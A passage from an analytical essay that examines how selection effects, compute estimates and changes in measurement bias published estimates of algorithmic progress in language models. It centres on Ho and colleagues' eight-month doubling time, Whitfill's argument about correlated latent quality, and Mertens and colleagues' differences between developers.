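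When developers do not disclose enough, Epoch AI sometimes estimates a model's compute from its benchmark scores. For example, it estimated that Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro used 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, and marked the figure as low-precision. Such estimates are useful for tracking the growth of compute, but they make a study of efficiency circular, because inferring compute from a score requires assuming how efficient the model is. If Gemini 1.5 Pro needed unusually little compute for its performance, the estimate would not reflect that. An efficiency study should leave these models out, even though this removes some of the most important recent ones.

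Other estimates are also uncertain. Epoch AI labels a record "Confident" if it should be accurate within a factor of 3, "Likely" within a factor of 10, and "Speculative" within a factor of 30, all with 90% confidence. If the errors are normally distributed on a logarithmic scale, a "Likely" record has a standard deviation of about 2 doublings, which is as large as the variation in latent quality implied by Mertens and colleagues' results. When a model with this label looks four times as efficient as its rivals, an error in its compute figure is a plausible explanation.

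### How compute growth depends on the choice of models

Epoch AI has measured how fast training compute grew in different subsets of the database. Its 2024 analysis used 333 notable models released since 2010. It defined frontier models as those whose training compute was among the ten highest to date when they were released.

| Models | Period | Growth in training compute per year (90% interval) |
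|---|---|---|
| All notable models | 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1 times (3.7 to 4.6) |
| Ten largest so far | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3 times (4.9 to 5.7) |
| Unusually large for their time | 2010 to May 2024 | 3.7 times (3.4 to 4.0) |
| All notable models | 2010 to June 2020 | 3.2 times (2.7 to 3.8) |
| Ten largest so far | 2010 to June 2020 | 6.9 times (5.9 to 8.0) |
| Notable language models | June 2017 to May 2024 | 9.5 times (7.4 to 12.2) |
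| Ten largest language models so far | mid-2020 to May 2024 | 5.0 times (3.1 to 7.3) |

If compute had grown 4.1 times a year among notable models in general and 5.3 times a year among the largest models from the start of 2010 to May 2024, its total growth would have been about 40 times greater among the largest models. Up to June 2020, the largest models' compute grew at more than twice the yearly rate of the whole set.

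The estimated growth rate also depends on the definition of "largest". In an earlier study, Epoch AI compared models with others from the same two-year window and kept those at least 0.76 standard deviations above the average on a logarithmic scale. If compute is roughly normally distributed on that scale, this keeps about the top 22% in every period. The old definition gives growth of 3.7 times a year on the newer data, close to the rate for all notable models. The newer definition limits "largest" to the top ten, however many models there are. At 18% a year, the number of notable models with compute estimates would have increased about tenfold in 14 years. The top ten in a larger field tend to be further above its average, which probably explains part of the faster growth.

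The yearly growth stays between 5.15 and 5.44 times whether frontier models are defined as the top 5, the top 20, or any number in between. Epoch AI has since narrowed its definition from the top ten to the top five, which is unlikely to change the measured rate much.

Growth in compute among the largest models also slowed around 2018, to a factor of about 4.2 a year. Epoch AI suggests, though not confidently, that early experiments used little of the computing power available, so developers could expand quickly until they needed large dedicated clusters. The estimate excludes AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two systems that learned to play the board game Go, because most of their compute went into simulating games. Including them lowers the recent rate to 3.3.

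For notable models as a whole, the rate was 3.2 up to June 2020 and 4.1 over the whole period, so their growth seems to have sped up. Epoch AI could not rule out a real acceleration, though its statistical tests did not clearly favour one. Citation lag may have contributed to the apparent increase, because many small models from 2022 to 2024 would not yet have had enough citations to qualify when Epoch AI did the analysis.

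Another cause of the rapid growth among language models is that they started well below the largest AI systems and caught up around 2020. After that, the biggest language models grew at about the same rate as the frontier. An analyst who extrapolated the 9.5-fold growth would have mistaken this catching up for a lasting trend.

These rates all describe growth in training compute, not algorithmic efficiency, but they affect efficiency estimates that attribute to algorithms whatever improvement compute does not explain. For example, if the effective compute of the largest models grows 16-fold a year and their training compute grows 5.3-fold, algorithms contribute a factor of 3.0, which is a doubling time of 7.5 months. An analyst who instead used the 4.1-fold growth of all notable models would attribute a factor of 3.9 to algorithms and get a doubling time of 6.1 months.

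## The perplexity dataset behind the eight-month doubling time

The figure usually cited for algorithmic progress in language models is a doubling time of about eight months. Ho and colleagues published it in March 2024, after fitting an equation to models from 2012 to 2023. They searched for papers that reported a score on one of three long-established tests, rather than starting from Epoch AI's list of notable models, so their sample has its own selection effects.

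### Perplexity and the fitted equation

A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next in a text. Its loss, L, is the average of −ln(probability) for the tokens that actually followed. Perplexity is e^L. A perplexity of 20 means the model is about as uncertain as if 20 tokens were equally likely to come next, so lower scores are better.

The three tests are WikiText-103, WikiText-2 and Penn Treebank. The two WikiText tests evaluate models on the same Wikipedia articles, but WikiText-103 has more training text and a larger vocabulary. Researchers have used these tests for years, which makes it possible to compare old recurrent networks with recent transformers.

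Ho and colleagues began with a scaling law, an equation that predicts a model's loss from its size and the amount of training data. They then let each part of the loss shrink over time:

L = (A / N^a) × e^(−p × t) + (B / D^b) × e^(−q × t)

N is the number of parameters, D the number of tokens in the training data, and t the number of years since a reference date. The first term is the loss due to the model's limited size, and the second is the loss due to limited data. A and B differ between the three tests because the tests' scores are not directly comparable. The other coefficients are the same for all three.

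| Coefficient | What it measures | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | How fast the first term falls as models get larger | 0.068 | 0.045 to 0.127 |
| p | How fast the first term falls each year | 0.004 | −0.058 to 0.032 |
| b | How fast the second term falls as data grow | 0.040 | 0.023 to 0.062 |
| q | How fast the second term falls each year | 0.036 | −0.002 to 0.080 |

The doubling time depends on the ratio of the yearly coefficients to the scaling coefficients. After t years, the data term is as small as it would have been at the reference date with e^(q × t / b) times as much data. Effective data therefore double when q × t / b equals ln 2, which takes ln 2 × b / q years. The same reasoning gives ln 2 × a / p years for effective model size. Training compute is approximately 6 × N × D, so the two growth rates add up:

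doubling time in years = ln 2 / (p / a + q / b).

The rounded estimates in the table give a doubling time of about 8.7 months. The published figure of 8.4 months is the median of 100 fits to resampled versions of the data, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

Neither p nor q differs significantly from zero on its own. When the estimate of progress in using parameters is higher, the estimate of progress in using data is lower, so the combined rate can be estimated more precisely than either part. Ho and colleagues also note that researchers tended to introduce better algorithms and larger models at the same time, which makes it hard to separate their effects.

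As in the toy model, a rising bar for publication could lower the scaling coefficients more than the yearly ones and make the doubling time look too short. For example, if the true value of b were 0.05 and the other coefficients were unchanged, the doubling time would be 10.7 months. The equation also assumes that developers with better algorithms do not systematically use more or less compute.

Ho and colleagues tried about 90 versions of the equation and tested how well each predicted the loss of models left out of the fit. Their preferred version explained about 91% of the variation in loss. The ten best versions together gave a median doubling time of 7.8 months, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months. Such tests can reveal a poorly chosen equation, but the left-out models come from the same selected sample. The resampling also draws only on that sample, so the interval of 4.5 to 14.3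 months does not include uncertainty about models missing from the sample.

### From 410 models to 231

The search produced about 410 models from 226 papers. If a paper reported only one model, Ho and colleagues included it. If a paper reported several, they added only those that used a different test, had a very different size or differed significantly in their algorithms.

When a paper had ten or more models, they preferred those with the lowest perplexity in their category, which are often printed in bold, so that a few large studies would not dominate the sample. They also left out minor variants, as well as ablations (versions with one component removed or changed to test its effect) that had the same number of parameters.

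This rule selects for the best runs. A figure may be bold because its method is better, or because that variant had the luckiest training run or the most careful tuning. The rule makes progress look too fast if later papers compare more variants than earlier ones or tune them more carefully.

Of the 410 models, 370 had all the required information. The main analysis used about 231, so missing information explains only 40 of the about 179 models that were excluded.

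The limit of three models per paper removed some of the others. Ho and colleagues give the number it removed as about 50 in one place and about 35 in another. It is also unclear whether the 231 models were counted before or after applying the limit. Depending on the answer, other exclusions removed roughly 90 to 140 models, more than the limit did.

These exclusions covered five kinds of model:

- models that look up text in an external store (retrieval)
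- models that keep a cache of recent text
- models that someone compressed or pruned after training
- models whose design came from an automated search
- models trained with the help of another model (distillation)

Ho and colleagues expected the models they left out to respond differently to changes in model size and data. Distillation and automated search also use compute that may go uncounted. But some of the excluded techniques save compute even when all of it is counted. If those techniques contributed a growing share of progress, leaving them out makes the measured rate too low.

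The sample has few models from before 2017. When Ho and colleagues allowed the rate of progress to change at the start of a chosen year, they found a pronounced speed-up for 2017 but only slight ones for the other years they tried between 2016 and 2020. The arrival of the transformer in 2017 might explain the pronounced speed-up, but they found no similar change at the start of 2018. With so little early data, a few unusually good or bad models could also produce it.

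About half the data remain when the sample is restricted to models that are not transformers. The central estimate of the doubling time is then 8.8 months, but the 95% interval runs from −30.6 to 34.8 months. A negative doubling time means that algorithms got worse, so this part of the sample cannot establish that there was any progress.

### What the check for correlated models can detect

Ho and colleagues tested the limit of three models per paper by removing it. They assumed that errors for models from the same paper were correlated, and estimated the correlation along with the other coefficients. The correlation was about 0.45 and the doubling time was 8.1 months, with a 95% interval of 2.9 to 13.8 months.

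This is good evidence that the limit of three did not drive the March 2024 result. It says much less about selection in general, partly because the method gives little weight to extra models from the same paper. For estimating an average, n equally correlated models are worth

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent ones. The dataset originally had 14 models from the paper on OPT, a family of language models. With a correlation of 0.45, those 14 models are worth about 2.0 independent ones, compared with 1.6 for three of them. The additional models can still help to show how performance depends on size, since they have similar training methods but different numbers of parameters.

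The check restored only models that Ho and colleagues had already collected. They describe it at one point as including all models from each paper, but their more detailed account refers to the 35 or so models that the limit had removed. Variants they passed over when first reading the papers would still be missing, as would the five excluded kinds of model. Neither version of the sample could include failed runs or unpublished models.

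Epoch AI has a public repository for the study's code, and Ho and colleagues state that they have released the data too. Other researchers could change the limit, or return to the 226 papers and enter every result in their tables, including those not in bold. Comparing the new fit with the original would directly measure the effect of the lowest-perplexity rule.

### How large the selection effects could be

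Small differences in perplexity correspond to large differences in compute. According to Ho and colleagues, a year of algorithmic progress lowers perplexity by around 10%. At a doubling time of 8.4 months, a year contains 1.43 doublings, so a model whose perplexity is 7% lower than expected appears to need only half as much compute.

This makes it possible to estimate the effect of the lowest-perplexity rule. Suppose choosing the best variant lowered perplexity by 2% in 2012 and by 5% in 2023. This would add about 0.3 years of apparent progress over the 11 years, and the true doubling time would be 8.6 months instead of 8.4. The rule would have to become much more selective to change the result substantially, and it applies only to papers with many models.

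Publication selection could have a larger effect because it applies to the whole sample. When Ho and colleagues predicted models left out of the fit, the typical error (root mean squared error) was about 0.22 in L, equivalent to two years of algorithmic progress or about three doublings of compute. Some of this error comes from inconsistent tests and an imperfect equation, but publication selects on reported scores, which reflect luck as well as real quality.

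In the toy model, s is therefore about 3 doublings. If papers had covered the best half of attempts in 2012 but only the best tenth in 2023, the true doubling time would be 10.3 months. If the filter had instead loosened by the same amount, the true doubling time would be 7.1 months. Both figures are only illustrations, since nobody knows how the filter changed. The spread could also be larger among all trained models, because the weakest ones probably never appeared in print.

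The calculation assumes a filter that depends only on latent quality. A rising standard for performance could cause a larger error. But a paper with a mediocre perplexity can still be published if its main contribution is something else, such as a faster design or a new dataset, and such papers weaken the filter.

| Selection step | Likely error in the doubling time | What the error depends on |
|---|---|---|
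| Publication of a perplexity score | Too short | Whether papers had to meet a standard that rose as models improved |
| Search for early papers | Too long | Whether the early models that remain were unusually efficient for their time |
| Missing parameter counts or data sizes | Unclear | Whether models with missing details were better or worse than others, and whether this changed |
| Preference for the lowest perplexity | Slightly too short | Whether later papers compared more variants or tuned them harder |
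| Omission of minor variants and ablations | Slightly too short | Whether papers included more of these weaker versions over time |
| Exclusion of five kinds of model | Too long | Whether these techniques saved a growing amount of compute after a full count |
| At most three models per paper | Small, direction unclear | Which models remained, and whether large papers became more common |

One robustness test shows how much missing information can matter. The main fit counts the size of the training dataset, regardless of how many times a model trained on it. Ho and colleagues also tried counting every token a model saw, including repeats, but they did not know the number of passes for about 90 models. The median doubling time was 3.5 months when they excluded those models and 9.1 months when they kept them and assumed a single pass.

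That gap reflects more than selection, because the assumption of a single pass must be wrong for some models. Ho and colleagues also consider a simple count of tokens unrealistic, since a model learns less each time data are repeated, and some papers report between 100 and 1,000 passes. The intervals are wide and overlap, running from 1.4 to 20.9 months without the models that have incomplete records and from 4.8 to 16.9 months with them. Still, the choice of how to handle those records moved the median by more than five months.

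### Changes in how researchers measured perplexity

A model's perplexity also depends on how researchers test it. Ho and colleagues think the improvement of around 10% a year is too large for more favourable tests to explain.

Some individual choices have effects that large or larger. Switching from whole words to parts of words lowered perplexity by about 30% in one older network. Cleaning up the formatting of the test text lowered it by about 10% on WikiText-103. In a copy of the smaller GPT-3 design, adding Wikipedia and other high-quality text to the training data without increasing the total amount reduced perplexity on WikiText from 8.27 to 5.59.

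A 30% reduction equals more than three years of estimated progress. In the extreme case where it applied to every model at the end of the period and none at the beginning, the true doubling time would be about 12 months. This case is extreme because most models tested on the same benchmark had similar vocabularies. Adding a term for vocabulary size to the equation gave a doubling time of 8.0 months, so changes in vocabulary seem to have had little effect on the estimate.

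Smaller changes in several testing choices are harder to rule out. If more favourable tests lowered perplexity by an average of 2% a year, the true doubling time would be 10.4 months. Ho and colleagues are probably right that changes in testing cannot account for the whole trend, but their argument is compatible with a contribution of this size.

A model with a longer context can use more of the preceding text, which usually helps it predict the next token. Ho and colleagues roughly estimate that the yearly reduction in loss from growing context lengths was 10–60% as large as the reduction from algorithmic progress. This is a real improvement if better algorithms made long contexts practical. But if developers tested an older model with a short context when it could have used a longer one, the comparison overstates the gain from newer algorithms.

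### A 22,000-fold gain that nobody observed

Extrapolated from 2014 to 2023, the estimated progress was equivalent to using about 22,000 times as much compute. Ho and colleagues warn that they saw no gain as large as 10,000-fold in their data. Their direct comparisons with GPT-2 and other older models gave halving times of roughly 6 to 15 months, but each covered only a few years.

A more complete sample would probably not fill this gap. To observe such a gain, an analyst would need an old model and a recent one that achieved the same performance with 22,000 times less compute. About 80% of the models with known compute used between 4 × 10^17 and 10^22 FLOP, a range of only 25,000-fold. The old model would have to be near the top of that range, and probably no one trained language models with that much compute in 2014.

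Some improvements save different amounts of compute at different scales, so the full 22,000-fold gain may not exist at any single scale. Improvements that were each measured at the scale of their own time can compound to that figure even if no small modern model could match an old model trained with 22,000 times as much compute. Epoch AI therefore cautions against using the fitted equation to predict the performance of models with small compute budgets.

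The extrapolation is also very sensitive to the doubling time. The 22,000 figure comes from combining several versions of the equation. Over nine years, a doubling time of 8.4 months would give a gain of about 7,400-fold, while 6.1 months, the main estimate in the later version of the study, would give about 210,000-fold.

### The revised estimate

Ho and colleagues presented the later version at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, at the end of 2024. They had rechecked the data and corrected errors, but they still reported about 410 models from 226 papers and used about 231 of those models in the analysis. Their preferred equation now gave a doubling time of 6.1 months, which raised the estimate of yearly progress from 2.7-fold to 3.9-fold.

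| Analysis | March 2024, in months (95% interval) | NeurIPS version, in months (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred equation | 8.4 (4.5 to 14.3) | 6.1 (3.3 to 11.3) |
| Several versions combined | 7.8 (1.5 to 17.6) | 7.5 (1.7 to 22.5) |
| No limit per paper, with correlation | 8.1 (2.9 to 13.8) | 4.5 (1.5 to 9.9) |
| Adjusted for vocabulary size | 8.0 (4.0 to 17.1) | 5.5 (2.6 to 11.8) |
| Allowing for loss that no model can avoid | 8.8 (4.2 to 18.7) | 5.4 (2.4 to 10.8) |

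The abstract still gives approximately eight months, but this now reflects the combined estimate of 7.5 months rather than the preferred equation. The rounded interval is 2 to 22 months, which matches the range of 1.5 to 64 times a year given earlier. It is wide partly because Ho and colleagues changed how they combined the equations. They had previously used the ten best-performing combinations of equation and settings, several of which could be similar. They now included each type of equation once, with its best settings, to represent the disagreement between equations more fully.

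The 95% interval for the preferred equation changed from 4.5–14.3 months to 2.4–14.8. Ho and colleagues point out that the new central estimate is well within the old range, but correcting records in a sample of about the same size still moved the estimate by 2.3 months, a larger effect than that of a moderate change in publication selection in the example above.

The check without the limit per paper is also less reassuring than before. It now gives a doubling time of 4.5 months instead of 6.1, or 6.3-fold progress a year instead of 3.9-fold. The intervals overlap so much that the difference could be noise. If it is real, it is the opposite of the usual concern about selection, because bringing back the extra models made progress look faster. This may be because comparisons between models from the same paper changed the estimated benefit of size and data.

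The revised study adds a check for leaked test text. Ho and colleagues found that about 85% of the models had trained on a benchmark's training text but not its test text, about 2% had trained on neither, and about 13% had trained on both, which can make a model's perplexity misleadingly low. When they fitted the equation only to the 85%, the doubling time was 5.7 months, with a 90% interval of 1.7 to 12.6 months. Leaked test text therefore does not seem to explain the fast rate of progress.

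The corrections also weakened one argument for the preferred type of equation, which was that it fit the data much better than a simpler version. The simpler version, which Ho and colleagues had rejected, used only total compute and tended to give doubling times of one to five months. In the March 2024 data, its average squared error on left-out models was 0.72, compared with about 0.05 for the preferred equation. In the revised data, the figures were 0.055 and about 0.047. Poor fit alone is no longer enough reason to reject the simpler version, although it still predicts less well and unrealistically assumes that a model with a single parameter could perform well given enough data.

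## Whether better algorithms go with more compute or with less

The equation behind the eight-month estimate assumes that, among models of the same date, those with better algorithms use neither more nor less compute than the rest. Whitfill (2025) argues in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* that this is unlikely. Developers can test an algorithm in small experiments before they decide how large a model to train with it, and what they know about its quality influences how much compute they use. An analyst who sees only dates, compute and scores can then mistake the effect of compute for the effect of better algorithms, or the reverse.

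### How the correlation biases the estimate

Ho and colleagues' equation assumes that all labs are equally good at a given date, so Whitfill adds a term for latent quality. To keep the algebra short, the note considers only dataset size and ignores the loss that no model can avoid. The argument works in the same way for compute, and the toy model from earlier already has the right form:

performance = c + g × t + e.

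As before, c is compute in doublings, t the date in years, g the true number of doublings of efficiency a year, and e latent quality, which the analyst cannot observe. Suppose that compute grows by h doublings a year. Suppose also that, among models of the same date, each extra doubling of compute comes with k extra doublings of latent quality. Apart from a constant,

e = k × (c − h × t) + u,

where u is the part of latent quality that has nothing to do with compute or date. Substituting this into the first equation gives

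performance = (1 + k) × c + (g − k × h) × t + u.

A regression on compute and date therefore gives 1 + k as the value of a doubling of compute, when the true value is 1, and g − k × h as the value of a year. The estimated rate of progress is the second divided by the first:

measured doublings per year = (g − k × h) / (1 + k).

If k is positive, the estimate wrongly attributes some of the effect of better algorithms to compute. Because compute also grows over time, the estimate then attributes too little of the improvement to the date. Both errors make progress look too slow. They reverse if k is negative, and progress looks too fast. The table assumes a true doubling time of 12 months and compute that doubles every six months, roughly the historical rate that Ho and colleagues cite.

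| k | Apparent value of a doubling of compute | Apparent value of a year | Measured doubling time (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0 | no progress |
| 0.25 | 1.25 | 0.5 | 30 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 12 |
| −0.25 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 6 |
| −0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 3 |

Whitfill proves the result about the sign under four conditions. Three are uncontroversial: datasets have grown over time, more data helps, and algorithms have improved. The fourth is that k is greater than −1. If k were −1, models with more compute would have algorithms just enough worse to cancel the benefit of the compute, so compute would seem useless and the formula would not work.

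Plausible arguments support either sign of k. A company with a very large dataset probably has strong data engineers, and such companies tend to have good algorithms too, which would make k positive. But a company with much better algorithms than its rivals may already have the leading product at a modest scale, so it would have little reason to train a larger model. Whitfill imagines Anthropic beating xAI this way with less data.

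Latent quality can also rise with compute without anyone choosing it, because some improvements, such as the switch from LSTMs to transformers, raise efficiency more in large training runs than in small ones. If two developers adopt the transformer in the same year, the one with more compute gains more from it, and an equation with a single yearly factor will count the difference as an effect of compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* considers an extreme case in which better algorithms bring no benefit until a developer has enough compute to use them.

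### How large the bias could be

Whitfill ran a simulation to see how much the correlation matters. It used the real dataset sizes and dates from Ho and colleagues' sample, but the losses were simulated. Whitfill set the data exponent (b in the fitted equation) to 0.37 and the true rate of progress to 45% a year, about half of what Ho and colleagues found for data. Whitfill gave each model a random latent quality, varied the correlation between quality and dataset size from −1 to 1, and fitted the regression 1,000 times for each correlation.

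The estimated continuous growth rate was only 16.5% a year with a correlation of 0.5, and 93% with a correlation of −0.5. These rates correspond to doubling times for effective data of about 50 months and 9 months, while the true doubling time was about 18 months.

Under the formula above, the two results imply that the strength of this selection, k, was about 0.25 in one case and −0.25 in the other, and that datasets in the sample grew about 2.6-fold a year. It is not an extreme assumption that quality rises or falls by a quarter of a doubling for each doubling of data, yet it changes the estimate by a factor of two or more in either direction.

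Whitfill warns against taking the exact sizes seriously, because they depend on how much latent quality varies. The simulation set the standard deviation of latent quality, by assumption, to half the average progress since the reference year. Doubling that standard deviation would double k. A correlation of 0.5 would then hide all the progress, and one of −0.5 would make progress look about four times as fast as it was.

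### How missing models create a correlation

Even if developers chose their compute without regard to their algorithms, the models in a dataset could show a correlation between compute and algorithmic quality. Suppose developers train four models in a year. Two use the reference amount of compute, and two use four times as much, which is two doublings. At each compute level, one model has a latent quality of −1 and the other has +1. Researchers publish only the models whose performance reaches 1.

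| Compute (doublings) | Latent quality | Performance | Published |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −1 | No |
| 0 | +1 | 1 | Yes |
| 2 | −1 | 1 | Yes |
| 2 | +1 | 3 | Yes |

Compute and quality are unrelated across all four models. Among the three survivors, the small model has a quality of +1 and the two large ones average zero, so k is −0.5. The small model's performance is 1 and the large ones average 2. Two doublings of compute therefore appear to add only one doubling of performance, so compute looks half as useful as it is.

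Now suppose that compute and typical quality each double every year, and the bar rises by two doublings, so it always excludes the same one of the four models. The survivors' average performance then rises by two doublings a year. A regression attributes only half a doubling of this to the extra compute and the other one and a half to the date. Because each doubling of compute appears to add only half a doubling of performance, the analyst concludes that a year of algorithmic progress was worth three doublings of compute. The true figure is one, so the estimated doubling time is 4 months instead of 12.

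If the bar stays at 1 instead, the two errors cancel and the doubling time is correct, as in the earlier example of a fixed bar.

The effect can be just as strong in a more realistic sample. In Mertens and colleagues' data, models at the 95th percentile used 1,321 times as much compute as those at the 5th, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about three doublings. Suppose latent quality has a standard deviation of 2.1 doublings, as estimated earlier from the same study, and compute doubles every six months. If researchers published only the better-performing half of each year's models, which is stricter than real publication, a true doubling time of 12 months would appear to be between four and five months.

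Survivorship can also create the opposite correlation. Suppose developers publish all their small models but cancel a large run whenever small tests of its algorithm disappoint. The large model with a quality of −1 is then missing. The remaining large model has a quality of +1 and the small ones average zero, so k is +0.5. If compute and quality again rise by one doubling a year, the estimated rate is a third of a doubling a year, and the doubling time appears to be three years. Publication standards and cancelled runs therefore bias the estimate in opposite directions, and lists of finished models do not show which effect is larger.

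Errors in the compute figures have the same effect as a negative correlation. If an analyst records too much compute for a model, the model seems both larger and less efficient than it is. With a true spread in compute of three doublings and a typical recording error of one, k is −0.1. In the setting of the first table, this shortens the estimated doubling time from 12 months to 9.

### The claim that progress is overstated ninefold

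Whitfill also looks for evidence of which sign is correct. Ho and colleagues estimated the data exponent at 0.04 from historical models. Whitfill puts it at about 0.37 from experiments where every model uses the same algorithms, so differences in latent quality can't bias the estimate.

A negative correlation would produce a historical exponent far below the experimental one. Dividing the yearly coefficient by 0.37 instead of 0.04 makes estimated progress in using data about nine times slower. Whitfill offers this as a first estimate of how much Ho and colleagues overstated progress. The same correction applied to compute would lengthen a doubling time of 8.4 months to more than six years.

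The experimental exponent is uncertain too. It comes from a 2022 study in which Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 language models. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues reconstructed 240 of the results from the position and colour of points in a published chart, refitted the equation and obtained 0.37. The original fit gave 0.28 because the fitting procedure had stopped too early. With 0.28, the overstatement would be about sevenfold. The historical exponent has a 95% interval of 0.023 to 0.062, so even if 0.37 is exactly right, the overstatement could be anywhere from 6-fold to 16-fold.

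A larger problem is that the ninefold figure corrects only the data exponent, although by Whitfill's own formulas the correlation also changes the yearly coefficient. To reduce an exponent of 0.37 to 0.04, k would have to be about −0.89. With datasets growing 2.6-fold a year, the yearly coefficient would then be about 0.31 even if algorithms had not improved at all. Ho and colleagues estimate 0.036. Both numbers could be right only if algorithms became much worse over the decade, which nobody believes. So in this simplified model, selection cannot fully explain the gap between the exponents.

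Part of the gap arises because the exponents describe different quantities. Besiroglu and colleagues' equation includes an irreducible loss of 1.82, which remains however large the model and dataset are, and their exponent describes how fast the rest of the loss falls. Ho and colleagues' main equation has no such term, so their exponent describes how fast the total loss falls. For a very large model, Besiroglu and colleagues' equation implies that total loss falls with an exponent of about 0.09 at 5 billion tokens and 0.02 at 500 billion, the two ends of the experiments' range. The historical value of 0.04 lies between them. Some of the gap may remain, because many older models trained on far less data. At 100 million tokens the same equation would give 0.21, though the experiments did not cover datasets that small.

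Ho and colleagues considered this explanation and gave it little weight, because adding an irreducible loss to their equation hardly changed the exponents. But their estimates of that loss were close to zero on all three tests, so the new equation was almost the same as the old one. They acknowledge that their data are poorly suited to estimating this term. If leaving it out is the main reason for the low exponent, the doubling time may still be about right, because the omission shrinks the yearly coefficient and the data exponent by roughly the same factor and their ratio stays much the same.

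Their preferred explanation is the range of compute in the data. They compared the scaling law from Hoffmann and colleagues with an older law from Kaplan and colleagues, which has a much smaller exponent. The two laws have similar slopes between about 10^18 to 10^19 FLOP and 10^22 FLOP, but differ sharply outside that range. Most models in the historical sample fall within or just below it, so it is hard to distinguish a large exponent from a small one using this sample. This is consistent with the calculation above, since equations with very different exponents can predict similar losses over a limited range. The explanation accounts for the mismatch without selection, but does not rule selection out.

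In a footnote, Whitfill calls the argument for the ninefold figure "very much a first-pass argument" and adds that the two exponents could differ for many reasons besides selection. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) cite the note in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, where they write that correcting the bias may reduce estimated progress by "about an order of magnitude". They say "may", but don't mention that Whitfill considered the comparison a rough first attempt.

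Their sentence also follows a mention of the 22,000-fold total gain, so a reader might wrongly conclude that the corrected total is around 2,000-fold. Whitfill's factor applies to the yearly rate, and a rate nine times slower would reduce that gain to about 3-fold. Gundlach and colleagues' own experiments found a larger gain, 7.9-fold over an LSTM, even in small models.

Another way to avoid the bias is to measure the effect of compute within a family of models that share the same algorithms, and then apply it to progress over time. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) does this for the time horizon, which the evaluation organisation METR defines as the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes in half of its attempts. The paper divides the yearly growth of the time horizon by the effect of compute within two families, Qwen-2.5 and Llama-3.1, to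 get the growth of effective compute. It then subtracts the growth of training compute to get algorithmic progress.

The result is a 3.5-fold gain a year, or a doubling time of 6.6 months, with a 95% interval of 2.3 to 12.5 months. This does not directly test Ho and colleagues' estimate, because it includes post-training and uses a different measure of performance. The paper also warns that two families may not represent other models. The growth rates still come from models that METR tested and that have compute estimates. Even so, the whole interval is far below a doubling time of six years.

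### How much developers differ

Whitfill's argument requires that labs differ in algorithmic quality within the same year. Mertens and colleagues measured these differences in their study of 809 language models.

They converted each model's MMLU-Pro score p, after correcting for random guessing, into log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). They then fitted

log-odds = constant + 0.79 × log10(compute) + period effect + developer effect + model effect.

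Ten times as much compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds. Other effects can be converted to the increase in compute that would raise the log-odds equally. Microsoft's developer effect of 1.41 is equivalent to multiplying compute by 10^(1.41 / 0.79), or about 61. DeepSeek's effect of 0.28 is equivalent to multiplying it by 2.3. Both effects are relative to a group of less prominent developers whose models use little compute. Differences in compute explain 32% of the variation in scores, while 47% remains unexplained after accounting for compute, period and developer.

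The midpoints of the first and last periods are about 19.5 months apart, so the 7.5-fold shared progress between them corresponds to a doubling time of roughly 6.7 months. But this figure depends heavily on the sample. Mertens and colleagues repeated the regression for ten major developers, then split those developers' models at the median level of compute. Their coefficients imply the following rates:

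| Sample | Number of models | Effect of ten times more compute (log-odds) | Shared progress, first to last period | Approximate doubling time (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All models | 809 | 0.79 | 7.5 times | 6.7 |
| Major developers | 122 | 0.89 | 2.2 times | 17 |
| Major developers, smaller half | 61 | 1.10 | 1.7 times | 25 |
| Major developers, larger half | 61 | 0.47 | 51 times | 3.4 |

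The estimates of 2.2 and 1.7 are not statistically different from no progress. In the larger half, compute appears to have little effect and progress appears very fast. A negative correlation or errors in the compute figures would produce this pattern. Errors probably contribute, because the parameter counts and dataset sizes for 16 models came from LifeArchitect.AI, a website whose figures for large proprietary models are estimates. Removing these models from the full sample did not change the main conclusions. The difference between the halves could also be real if large models now gain less from extra compute, or more from new algorithms.

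The sources of improvement differ between the most capable models and smaller ones. The best model of the first period was Meta's Llama 2 70B, and the best of the last was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which used nearly 5,000 times as much compute. The log-odds rose by 2.5, and the extra compute alone would have raised them by 2.9. Shared progress added 0.7 and the difference between the two companies added 0.3, but the model effect fell by 1.3, equivalent to cutting compute by a factor of about 44. This means GPT-4.5 used its compute less efficiently relative to other OpenAI models than Llama 2 70B did relative to other Meta models.

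Below the frontier, better methods mattered much more. The 50-fold reduction among major developers, mentioned earlier, is the difference between Google's Flan UL2, the first of their models to score 15%, and Nvidia's much smaller Minitron 4B. Shared progress and company-specific advantages contributed about equally. There is no such breakdown for the 8,000-fold reduction that includes smaller developers, because Mertens and colleagues did not publish the underlying results. Some of these savings may come from distillation, since the study lists teacher models among the possible sources of a developer's advantage.

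These results show that latent quality varies a great deal, but not whether it rises or falls with compute. Mertens and colleagues compared each developer's efficiency with the average size of its models relative to others of the same period. Developers whose models were ten times as large had an efficiency factor lower by 6.6, for example 3.4 instead of 10, but the estimate is too imprecise to distinguish from zero. In a different comparison, all ten major developers were more efficient than the baseline group of small developers, which suggests that efficiency rises with compute.

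The model effects can't settle the question either, because a regression of this kind is fitted so that whatever it leaves unexplained is uncorrelated with compute. If better algorithms went with larger models inside a company, that advantage would be included in the estimated effect of compute. GPT-4.5 is a suggestive case of a very large and relatively inefficient model, but its compute figure is one of the outside estimates. If that estimate is too high, the model was more efficient than it looks.

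Selection within the sample makes the negative result for developers harder to interpret. Seven of the ten major developers qualified because the data included more than three of their models and at least one scored above 30%. Mertens and colleagues added OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic because they had released well-known, high-performing models. A developer with little compute could meet either standard only with good algorithms, while one with a lot of compute could meet it with mediocre ones. As in the three-survivor example, this selection would produce a negative relationship even if none existed among developers in general. Mertens and colleagues found similar results when they added IBM, Mistral or Tencent, but those companies also had enough released models to study.

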